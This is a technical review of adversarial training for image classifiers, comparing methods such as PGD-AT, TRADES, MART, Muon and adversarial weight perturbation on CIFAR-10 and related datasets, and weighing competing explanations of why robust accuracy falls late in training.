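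The activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner there, and softplus is a smooth version of it. Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 points on a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, but the change was about half a point or less on the WideResNets. Several other activations did worse, and Pang and colleagues suggest that functions that never return negative values work better on CIFAR-10. However, four of those other activations worked so badly with the default weight decay that Pang and colleagues trained them with a tenth of it. Low weight decay reduced robustness elsewhere in the study, so it may explain part of their poor results.

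Eval-mode batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on the six networks tested and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points either way. The study included it in its recommended recipe, along with a batch size of 128, SGD with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005. It can also mislead comparisons of methods, because if a paper adopts it only for the new method, that method will seem to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

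Network architecture also affected robust accuracy, and not only through size. A DenseNet-121, in which every layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, reached 51.6% under AutoAttack, three points more than the ResNet-18, despite having fewer weights.

### Stopping the attack early

The last row of the table concerns a different technique that is also called early stopping but is unrelated to the choice of epoch. Friendly adversarial training, proposed in 2020 in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stops the PGD attack on a training image once the network misclassifies it, or a few steps later, so the network learns from milder examples. The number of extra steps increases during training.

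Pang and colleagues tried three schedules for these increases on two networks. Clean accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.0 points, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.1. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, fell by 1.9 to 2.8 points, so much of the apparent advantage came from testing with PGD-10.

This doesn't rule out friendly training at other settings. The network its inventors released scores 53.5% under AutoAttack with 84.5% clean accuracy, while the versions here, on the same type of network, scored 49.4% to 50.2% with more than 88% clean accuracy. The released network is more robust but less accurate on clean images, and the two probably differ in more than the rule for stopping the attack.

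### A second controlled comparison

In the same month, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about TRADES using separate code. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, they trained more than 150 networks to find out which parts of adversarial training matter.

They compared losses with all other settings fixed, training a WideResNet-28-10 with each method for up to 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. During training they attacked 1,024 held-out images with 40-step PGD and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. They trained two networks per setting and used the same images to choose between them, so neither choice used the test set. The final attack combined two versions of Auto-PGD with a further targeted attack. On Rice and colleagues' released network, it measured a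 robust accuracy of 53.38%, almost the same as AutoAttack's 53.42%.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust, with extra images | Clean, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 50.80% | 84.85% | 58.41% | 90.93% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 82.74% | 59.45% | 88.36% |
| MART | 51.93% | 80.51% | 58.25% | 90.45% |

The PGD-AT figures are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation in robust accuracy of 0.23 points without extra images and 0.25 with them. TRADES leads by 1.1 and 1.0 points respectively, between four and five times the standard deviation. The TRADES figures come from the better of two runs, which gives them a slight advantage over an average, but with this much variation the advantage should be little more than a tenth of a point. Gowal and colleagues state that their result contradicts that of Rice and colleagues.

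Clean accuracy again changes in the opposite direction, by 2.1 points without extra images and 2.6 with them. The 2.1-point change is less certain because PGD-AT's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. This variation probably arose because the most robust epoch came earlier in some runs than in others.

Without extra images, MART matches TRADES in robust accuracy but has 4.3 points lower clean accuracy. With extra images, its robust accuracy is no better than that of PGD-AT. Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to produce mild gradient masking. In an extreme case, a very large network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

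In both October 2020 studies, TRADES leads by about one to two points on Wide ResNets when the two methods stop early and share their settings. This lead is far smaller than the 9.6 points of 2019 and about the same as the gain Gowal and colleagues got from weight averaging, which requires no change to the loss.

### The same recipe five years later

A common recipe reduces the disagreement between papers but doesn't remove it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, used the 110-epoch schedule for their comparisons on a ResNet-18 and averaged three runs. PGD-AT scored 46.74% under AutoAttack and TRADES 47.62%, with clean accuracies of 82.92% and 79.67%. Pang and colleagues had reported AutoAttack scores of 48.51% and 48.96% on the same type of network. Each method's score differs more between the two papers than the two methods differ within either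 paper. Copying a baseline from another paper can therefore produce or hide a gain of this size, even when the stated settings match.

Wang and Liu also tested datasets with more classes, using the same settings. PGD-AT scored 25.02% on CIFAR-100 and TRADES 24.51%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, PGD-AT scored 17.07% and TRADES 16.60%. The margins are only about half a point, and the TRADES weight β stayed at 6, a value chosen for CIFAR-10. Still, these results give no reason to expect TRADES's lead on CIFAR-10 to carry over to other datasets. Pang and colleagues had cautioned that their own findings might not apply elsewhere.

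Borrowed numbers still appear alongside such controlled tests. Wang and Liu compared their full method with 12 recent defences, using the best result for each defence from its original paper, two other papers and any runs of their own. On WideResNet-34-10, their method scores 54.97%, against 54.78% for the best of the 12. An unnoticed change of settings can cause a much larger difference than this 0.19-point lead.

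### Muon and the choice of optimiser

Newer optimisers reopen the question of settings, because each has its own best learning rate and weight decay. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, tested one that had become popular for training large language models. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and evens out each update. Any matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon first scales the update down so that none exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces each singular value s by

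$$s \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^3$$

which drives all the nonzero ones towards 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The update then acts with nearly equal strength in every direction in which the gradient had any effect, so no single direction can dominate. Yan and colleagues proved that, together with weight decay, this puts a ceiling on how large the weight matrices can grow, though the ceiling was far above the values they observed.

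They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at slightly altered weights where the loss is higher. The table shows robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints after ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Optimiser | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | SGD | 45.8% | 41.7% |
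| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | AdamW | 39.6% | 38.6% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Muon | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | SGD | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AdamW | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Muon | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | SAM | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B | SGD | 31.0% | 26.2% |
| ViT-B | Muon | 30.4% | 19.9% |
| ViT-B | SAM | 28.1% | 28.5% |

On the WideResNet, Muon beats SGD by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint, but the SGD baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues had reached 52.2% with SGD on this type of network in 2020, eight points more than SGD reaches here and 5.5 more than Muon. A high learning rate may be the reason. Yan and colleagues started their convolutional networks at 1.0, ten times the usual value, and Rice and colleagues had found that starting at even 0.5 lowered a ResNet-18's score by more than four points. Yan and colleagues also report the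 same three scores, identical to the second decimal, for both their default Auto-PGD attack and AutoAttack, so it is unclear which attack produced them. If it was Auto-PGD, the weaker of the two, the gap to the 2020 result is even larger.

Comparing the best and last checkpoints depends less on how strong the baseline is, because both come from the same run. SGD lost robust accuracy late in training on all three networks. Muon lost almost none on the ResNet-18 but more than ten points on ViT-B, and SAM held steady on both networks where Yan and colleagues tried it. They conclude that Muon speeds up early training but does not prevent robust overfitting, and they recommend using validation images to choose the checkpoint.

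They add that the validation attack should match the kind of robustness one wants. In one run, they trained a WideResNet-34-20 with Muon against both the usual ℓ∞ limit and an ℓ₁ limit on the total size of all the changes. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.9% under the ℓ∞ attack and from 47.7% to 11.1% under the ℓ₁ attack. Validating only with the ℓ∞ attack would have missed the larger drop.

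## Why robust accuracy falls as training continues

Better training settings change how far robust accuracy falls late in training, but they don't explain why it falls. Rice and colleagues proposed no cause, though later papers have proposed several. Any explanation has to account for why ordinary training on the same images barely overfits, and why the fall in adversarial training usually begins soon after a cut in the learning rate.

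### Too little data for a harder task

The oldest explanation came from Schmidt and colleagues in 2018, before the 2020 finding. They argued on theoretical grounds that a classifier needs many more training images to be robust on new images than to be accurate on them. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) recount in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that Schmidt's group also trained networks to almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images and found them much worse on test images. Robustness is harder to achieve because the network has to give the correct label throughout a small region around each image, not just at the image itself.

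A shortage of data explains a gap between training and test accuracy better than it explains why robust accuracy falls during training. The early-stopped network and the final one learned from the same 50,000 images, so those images were enough to reach the higher robust accuracy that further training then reduced. Gowal and colleagues showed that more data helps, but even with 500,000 extra images, Rice and colleagues' network finished training with robust accuracy well below that of its best epoch.

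### Memorising hard images and mismatched labels

A network can also overfit by memorising individual training images. To test whether this can happen under attack, Dong, Xu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising each image's label. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. PGD-AT failed to converge, apparently because its gradients changed too abruptly between updates, but it too fitted the random labels when the team started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones. Networks of this size therefore have enough capacity to memorise attacked images.

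One proposed explanation is that robust overfitting comes from memorising labels that are too confident. A training label puts 100% probability on one class. But some images lie near the boundary between two classes, and a good classifier would split the probability between those classes on attacked copies of these images. To match the label anyway, the network has to learn details peculiar to those images, which makes it less robust on others.

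Two observations fit this account. Robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small, presumably because the original label still suits a slightly changed image. The same images were also hard for different networks. The team trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, so the two rankings ordered about 92% of image pairs the same way. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the image, but this alone doesn't show that the difficult images cause the fall in robust accuracy.

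Changing the labels is a more direct test. The team added a penalty that pulls the prediction for an attacked image towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the clean image. An image whose predictions have always been ambiguous therefore gets a softer target. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.0 point between the best and final checkpoints, compared with 5.9 points for PGD-AT. With label smoothing, which softens every label equally, it fell by 4.6 points. Softening works much better when it depends on the image, as expected if the explanation is correct. However, the penalty also slows any change in the predictions and could reduce overfitting that way.

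Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace the fall in robust accuracy to label noise introduced by the attack. Suppose an ideal observer is certain that a photograph shows a cat, but gives its attacked copy only a 90% chance of being a cat. Training still labels the copy "cat" with certainty. Over many such copies, this has the same effect as giving about 10% of them the wrong label, even if no single copy looks mislabelled. The usual perturbation limit of 8/255 should keep the true label from changing, but on this account a shift in the probabilities is enough to cause the noise.

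They proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, pₑ, in a training set of N attacked images:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_m\,(1-q)}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_M}{2}\right] - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. L limits how fast that probability can change with the image, and σₘ and σ_M are lower and upper limits on its curvature. The last term allows for sampling error, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For small ε, the bound grows with ε and with the share of ambiguous images. The proof assumes that the attacker uses an ideal classifier that gives the true label probabilities. The bound for a real network subtracts further terms and implies label noise only if the result is above zero.

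Their most informative experiment used adversarial images that stayed fixed throughout training. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once with an attack on an already robust network, then used standard training to fit a new network to the results. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the unmodified images, or on images with random Gaussian noise of up to 80/255. Adversarial perturbations can therefore cause overfitting even when the attack never adapts to the network being trained. The experiment used a tenth of the usual data and twice the usual perturbation limit, so it shows that this mechanism can work, but not how much of the usual fall in robust accuracy it causes.

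Adversarial training at 8/255 also overfit less when the training set included only images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. Training on the softer predictions of an earlier robust network instead of the original labels, with the amount of softening tuned on validation images, reduced the fall in robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

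Label noise is also known to cause double descent during ordinary training. Dong, Liu and Shang looked for the same effect in much longer runs of adversarial training with a fixed learning rate. The robust error of a WideResNet-28-5 rose, as usual, but fell again after about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network rose without recovering, and that of a small one fell throughout. Rice and colleagues' runs were too short to show the second fall. The theory does not explain why accuracy starts to fall at a learning-rate cut.

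### Images that become easy

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which images cause the overfitting. They trained pre-activation ResNet-18s with perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255. With small limits, most attacked training images had a low loss and the networks did not overfit. The networks did overfit with large limits, where the attacked images had a mix of low and high losses.

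In training at 8/255, Yu and colleagues found that the network still overfitted clearly when they removed high-loss images from about epoch 100, just before overfitting normally begins, but not when they removed low-loss images from the start of training. Most of the effect came from images that reached a low loss only after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, rather than from those that were already easy. They suggest that the attack becomes too weak for these images as the network becomes more robust, and that training on them eventually does harm.

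The experiment doesn't show why easy images would do harm. A simpler explanation is that removing an image once its loss is low works like early stopping for that image, because the network can no longer fit it more closely. Any theory in which robust accuracy falls because the network fits the training images too closely would predict the same result. An image's loss can also fall from high at epoch 90 to low at epoch 150 because the network memorised it, so some of the images that became easy may be ones that Dong, Xu and colleagues would call hard.

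That doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. If the hardest images were the main cause, removing high-loss images at epoch 100 should have helped more. Dong, Xu and colleagues also tested co-teaching, in which two networks each choose training images for the other, normally those with the lowest loss. It reduced the fall under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.1, so discarding high-loss images nearly stopped the overfitting. The results may differ because co-teaching normally filters from early in training, while Yu and colleagues began at around epoch 100.

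### A learning-rate cut that favours the network

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, tried to explain when the fall happens. They describe adversarial training as a game between the attack, which changes the images to raise the loss, and the trainer, which changes the weights to lower it. At a high learning rate, the two stay roughly in balance. After the learning rate is cut, smaller updates let the network fit fine local detail, and it learns to correctly classify attacked training images that it previously misclassified.

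Their account relies on non-robust features, patterns that help to identify a class but that a small perturbation can reverse. For example, the attack might add a dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat, causing the network to classify it as a dog. After the learning-rate cut, the network memorises the correct label and so learns to associate that pattern with cats. Images of real dogs in the test set contain similar patterns. An attacker can now make the network classify a dog as a cat by strengthening a pattern already in the image, which is easier than adding one from another class.

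If this explanation is right, a network that mistook many attacked training cats for dogs before the learning-rate cut should mistake more attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these training and test errors rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. The two kinds of test mistake in each pair of classes also became more equally common.

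They also checked the memorising step. They saved attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to the same network from epoch 150 onwards. It classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not. Robust overfitting began whenever they cut the rate and did not appear by the end of training if they never cut it. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, caused larger falls in robust accuracy.

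Other experiments contradict the claim that robust overfitting requires a cut in the learning rate. In Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, the learning rate was low from the start, and robust accuracy declined before the first cut. Dong, Liu and Shang found robust overfitting with a fixed learning rate. They also found overfitting on fixed attacked images, where there was no game between attacker and model to unbalance. A weaker version of the theory fits these results better. It holds that a low learning rate makes memorising easier, whether the rate starts low or is cut later. The cat-and-dog mechanism also closely resembles label noise, since the harm comes from learning a dog-like pattern under the label "cat".

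### Training loss and classification error

Mądry and colleagues' formula treats adversarial training as a zero-sum game. The attacker and the trainer use the same loss, so the attacker gains exactly what the trainer loses. Robey (2024), in a chapter of the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues for a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker seeks classification errors and the trainer minimises cross-entropy as a practical substitute for them.

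Cross-entropy is a reasonable substitute for classification error when training a model. If the model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and lowering the loss limits the error. But an attacker who raises this bound may not cause any errors.

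Cross-entropy loss can be higher on a perturbation that the network classifies correctly than on one that fools it. Suppose there are three classes, and one permitted perturbation of an image gives the correct class a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each. The network is right, with a loss of 0.92. Another permitted perturbation gives the correct class 45%, one rival 50% and the last class 5%, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, and PGD-AT then trains on it. Croce and Hein's tests suggest that this matters in practice, because Auto-PGD became much stronger when they replaced cross-entropy with another loss.

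Ordinary training has no attack, so this mismatch cannot occur there. But the mismatch is present from the first epoch, so it does not obviously explain why robustness improves for 100 epochs before it declines. To explain the decline, it would have to worsen during training. This might happen if the network learns to resist perturbations that raise cross-entropy better than those that cause errors.

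### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) explain the fall in robust accuracy by the network's declining use of features that classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps to distinguish either from a bird or a frog but also makes a car look slightly more like a truck. Early in training, when the loss is high, learning to use wheels lowers it. Once the loss is low, using wheels keeps it from falling further, because a car's wheels also raise the score for "truck". The network then relies more on features unique to each class, which lowers the training loss but leaves the network with less evidence when an attack disrupts one of those features.

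To measure this, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class and computed the cosine similarity between every two classes. The sum of the positive similarities, called class attribution similarity (CAS), rises when classes share more features. With ten classes, its maximum is 90.

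| Measure | Checkpoint | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| CAS | Best | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |
| CAS | Last | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Robust accuracy | Epoch 10 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Robust accuracy | Best | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Robust accuracy | Last | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

Shared features peak at the best checkpoint and then decline sharply. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ₂ perturbation limit, and with a vision transformer. With a limit of 2/255, there was little overfitting, and the best and last checkpoints differed little.

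CAS alone is not a reliable measure of robustness, though. At 8/255, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than epoch 10 but is 5.6 points more robust. The loss of shared features could also be a side effect of memorising training images rather than the cause of the fall in robust accuracy. An experiment that kept the shared features fixed while the rest of training continued would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one.

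The paper supports the mechanism with a simplified linear model of three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. Above a certain ε, minimising the training loss sets the weights on the shared features to zero, even though using those features always increases the chance of a correct answer under attack. This shows that minimising the robust training loss doesn't always maximise robust accuracy. However, the analysis compares the final solutions for different values of ε, and doesn't describe a network that first learns the shared features and later stops using them.

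### Why a robust teacher can make a student overfit

The newest explanation comes from research on adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. Surprisingly, a more robust teacher sometimes makes the student overfit more. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute this to training images that the student cannot learn robustly.

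To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and kept each network's most robust checkpoint. They called a training image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks could therefore learn most of the images that MobileNet-V2 could not, so most of those images were not hopelessly mislabelled.

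A teacher model may be confident about an image because it uses a feature that the student model cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising accidental details of the image. If the teacher is unsure, the student can match it without learning anything from that image. Plain adversarial training uses labels that put all the probability on one class, as a teacher that was always certain would.

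Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a two-layer network with two classes. They assumed that the student cannot detect one of two useful features, and that the attack changes only the part of the image that contains the useful feature. Memorised noise eventually outweighs what the student has learned if the teacher is confident, but not if it is unsure. The proof allows very few unlearnable images (their number can grow no faster than the logarithm of the input size), so it doesn't directly cover the thousands they counted.

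Their experiments agree with the theory in two ways. A student that learned from an earlier copy of the same network overfitted less when that copy was saved at its best epoch than when it was saved at the end of training. The teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images also predicted the student's robustness well.

The number of unlearnable images does not predict how much a network overfits. A WideResNet-34-10 has less than a third as many as a ResNet-18, but in Yan and colleagues' runs with SGD it lost more robust accuracy after its best checkpoint. A larger network may memorise its unlearnable images more thoroughly, in which case overfitting would depend on both the number of these images and the network's ability to memorise them.

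### What theory proves about fitting noisy data

Fitting the training data exactly, called interpolation, can do little harm to ordinary accuracy even when some labels are wrong. The model may misclassify inputs in a small region around each mislabelled example, but new examples rarely fall there. An attacker, however, can move a nearby example into that region. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) demonstrated this on a simplified version of MNIST with some random labels. As the share of random labels increased, error under PGD rose sharply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Early stopping reduced this vulnerability by keeping the network from memorising the wrong labels.

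Donhauser and colleagues (2021) derived the error of linear models under attack in the limit of large datasets. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, report that this work found a higher error under attack for the interpolating solution with the smallest weights than for solutions fitted with a penalty on large weights. Hao and Zhang (2024) found that the error under attack can grow without limit even where the ordinary error approaches its ideal value. Peng and Yang caution that both results depend heavily on the assumed data distribution and on the model being linear.

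Early stopping helps in this setting because it has nearly the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent on a linear regression, starting from zero, would eventually reach the smallest interpolating solution. After t steps with learning rate η, the weight in a direction where the data have variance λ has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of its final value. With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, that is 99% for a variance of 1 but only 5% for a variance of 0.01. Fitting noise in low-variance directions takes large weights, and early stopping keeps those weights small. This limits the effect of an attack, because an attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance ε can shift a linear prediction by at most ε times the length of the weight vector.

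Peng and Yang went beyond linear models and proved a limit for every method that fits the training data closely. They consider regression in d dimensions, where each of n training values is a smooth function of the input plus an independent normal error ξᵢ. They also assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube. If a method fits every training value to within δ, its worst-case squared error under an attack of radius r is, up to a constant factor, at least

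$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,X_i\in B(x,r)}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where β measures how smooth the true function is. Every method faces the first two terms, from the attack and from having limited data. The third applies only to methods that fit the data closely. It covers all the training points that the attacker can reach from x and takes the one with the largest error beyond δ. If δ is larger than all the errors within reach, the term is zero.

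More data can make this third term worse. Under exact interpolation, the attacker looks for the nearby training point with the largest error. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, the largest error has a median size of 0.67 with one point in reach, 1.83 with ten and 2.70 with 100. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". This effect is compatible with the data-shortage explanation, because extra data still helps a method that doesn't fit the errors.

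The theorem concerns the finished function, however it was produced, so it doesn't directly prove anything about early stopping. But if training stops while the remaining differences are about as large as the noise, the function no longer fits closely, and the third term need not apply. The theorem is also only loosely connected to adversarially trained networks. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 was far from interpolating its attacked training images, since it still misclassified more than a third of them at the end of training.

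More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a related result for functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. If the labels contain noise with variance σ² and the function's average squared error on clean training data is R̂, then the gap between its test and training error under an attack of radius ρ is at least

$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

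With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.09 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09, compared with at least 0.16 when there is no attack. The guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack gets stronger, so this result shows that fitting noise creates a gap but can't explain why robust overfitting is worse at 8/255 than at 2/255. Both theorems also require label noise. The attack is a possible source, since in Dong, Liu and Shang's theory it creates label noise even when the original labels are correct.

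### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The table compares what each explanation predicts. Some entries follow from the proposed mechanism rather than from a test in the original paper.

| Proposed cause | Larger ε | Learning-rate cut | Removing training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Wider gap between training and test | No special role | Harmful |
| Hard images or mismatched labels | Larger fall | Makes memorising easier | Helps if the hard or ambiguous ones go |
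| Images that become easy | Fall appears only above a certain ε | Makes many images easy | Helps if the easy ones go |
| Trainer outpaces attack | Largest fall near 10/255 | Triggers the fall | No clear prediction |
| Loss and error differ | No clear prediction | No special role | No clear prediction |
| Loss of shared features | Fall grows, then shrinks | No special role | No clear prediction |
| Confident labels on unlearnable images | Larger fall, if more images become unlearnable | Makes memorising easier | Helps if the unlearnable ones go |

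How the fall varies with ε does little to distinguish these explanations, because nearly all of them are compatible with little overfitting at small limits and more at 8/255. Above 8/255, Wang and colleagues found that the fall peaked near 10/255 and then shrank, which seems to be evidence against the idea that label noise keeps growing with ε. However, they changed the number of attack steps along with ε, so the limit may not be the only reason. In Wei and colleagues' table, the fall shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255, but the best accuracy shrinks too. As a share of the best accuracy, the falls at the table's three limits are similar, at 11%, 12% and 10%. Much of the apparent improvement at large limits may therefore occur because the network has less accuracy to lose.

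Soft labels reduce overfitting in almost every study that tested them, but this doesn't identify the cause either, because the explanations based on mismatched labels, lost shared features and unlearnable images all predict it.

Several of these causes can act together. The attack may make some labels too confident, and a low learning rate may let the network memorise them. Memorisation could partly involve relying less on shared features, and the network would most need to memorise the images it cannot learn robustly. More data would help by reducing the effect of each memorised image. This combination explains why overfitting usually starts when it does, without requiring a cut in the learning rate, and why it also occurs on fixed attacked images.

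Published results conflict over which training images cause the overfitting. Yu and colleagues stopped it by removing easy images, while co-teaching nearly stopped it by discarding hard ones. Because both methods remove training data, and do so at different times, neither result alone identifies the harmful images. A better test would compare three runs that remove equal numbers of images starting at the same epoch. One run would remove images that no network learns robustly, another would remove those that become easy after the learning-rate cut, and the third would remove a random selection.

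## Changes that do beat the early-stopped baseline

In 2020, Rice and colleagues showed that the best-known improvement of the time added little once PGD-AT stopped at the right epoch, but they didn't show that early stopping is the best possible approach. If robust accuracy falls because the network fits its training images too closely, early stopping only keeps a checkpoint from before the fall, and that checkpoint has also learned less. A method that let training continue without this overfitting could beat early stopping. Several do, but by much less than they appear to when papers compare final checkpoints.

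### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) argued in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* that early stopping limits how much a network learns from its training images. Their early-stopped ResNet-18 classified only about 60% of the attacked training images correctly, at least 20 percentage points lower than the same network after 200 epochs. They wanted to keep the gains from longer training and still do well on new images.

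Their method, AWP, adds a second attack to training. PGD still changes the images, and a further step changes the network's own weights to raise the loss on the whole batch. The goal becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

where v is the change to the weights and the subscript l picks out the part belonging to layer l. The limit γ is relative to the size of the layer. With a γ of 0.005, the change to a layer can be at most half a percent as long as the layer's own weight vector. An absolute limit would make little sense, because in a network with ReLU activations one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without altering any prediction.

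For each batch, PGD-10 first attacks the images. The training program then takes one step on the weights, in the direction that raises the average loss on those attacked images, and scales it to the limit. Finally, it computes the gradient at the altered weights but applies the update to the original ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+v,\;x+\delta,\;y)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The program discards v after each update, and the procedure adds about 8% to training time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, one of the optimisers that Yan and colleagues tested, works similarly.

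A network with a single weight shows what adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) achieves. Suppose the loss has two minima, and w is the weight's distance from the nearer one. The loss is 100w² near the first minimum and 0.1 + w² near the second. Under ordinary training the first is better, because its loss reaches zero. If an adversary can shift the weight by up to 0.1, the worst-case losses are 1 and 0.11, so the second is better under AWP. The second minimum is flat, meaning that small changes to the weight barely raise the loss.

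Flatness should matter because the loss on test images is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on training images. If the test loss has its minimum at slightly different weights, a network in a narrow minimum of the training loss will have a much higher test loss, while one in a flat minimum will have only a slightly higher one. Wu and colleagues also cite a theoretical bound on the test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The bound includes the increase in training loss caused by this noise, and AWP reduces the worst-case increase.

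"Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" compared AWP with PGD-AT on pre-activation ResNet-18s, using Rice and colleagues' settings. The results are averages of five runs under 20-step PGD, with the usual perturbation limits of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 128/255 (ℓ₂).

| Dataset | Limit | PGD-AT, best | AWP, best | Gain at best | Gain at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 52.8% | 55.4% | 2.6 | 10.3 |
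| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂ | 69.2% | 72.7% | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 27.2% | 30.7% | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ₂ | 41.3% | 45.6% | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 53.4% | 59.1% | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| SVHN | ℓ₂ | 66.9% | 72.6% | 5.7 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, comparing only final checkpoints would show a gain of ten points, but early stopping alone would produce most of it. The remaining 2.6 points are a real improvement, since the standard deviation across runs was below 0.4. I trust the SVHN rows less because their PGD-AT baseline is weak. Rice and colleagues had already reached 61.0% and 74.8% on SVHN with PGD-AT, more than AWP reaches here, although they tested against a ten-step attack.

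Wu and colleagues also reran cutout, mixup and the two weight penalties at the strengths that had worked best in 2020, and again none of them beat early stopping.

The gains vary more under AutoAttack. All rows use a WideResNet-34-10 except the last two, which use a WideResNet-28-10 and extra images.

| Method | AutoAttack | With AWP | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
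| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.1 | +0.7 |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.1 | +0.3 |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Self-training, unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.5 | −1.4 |

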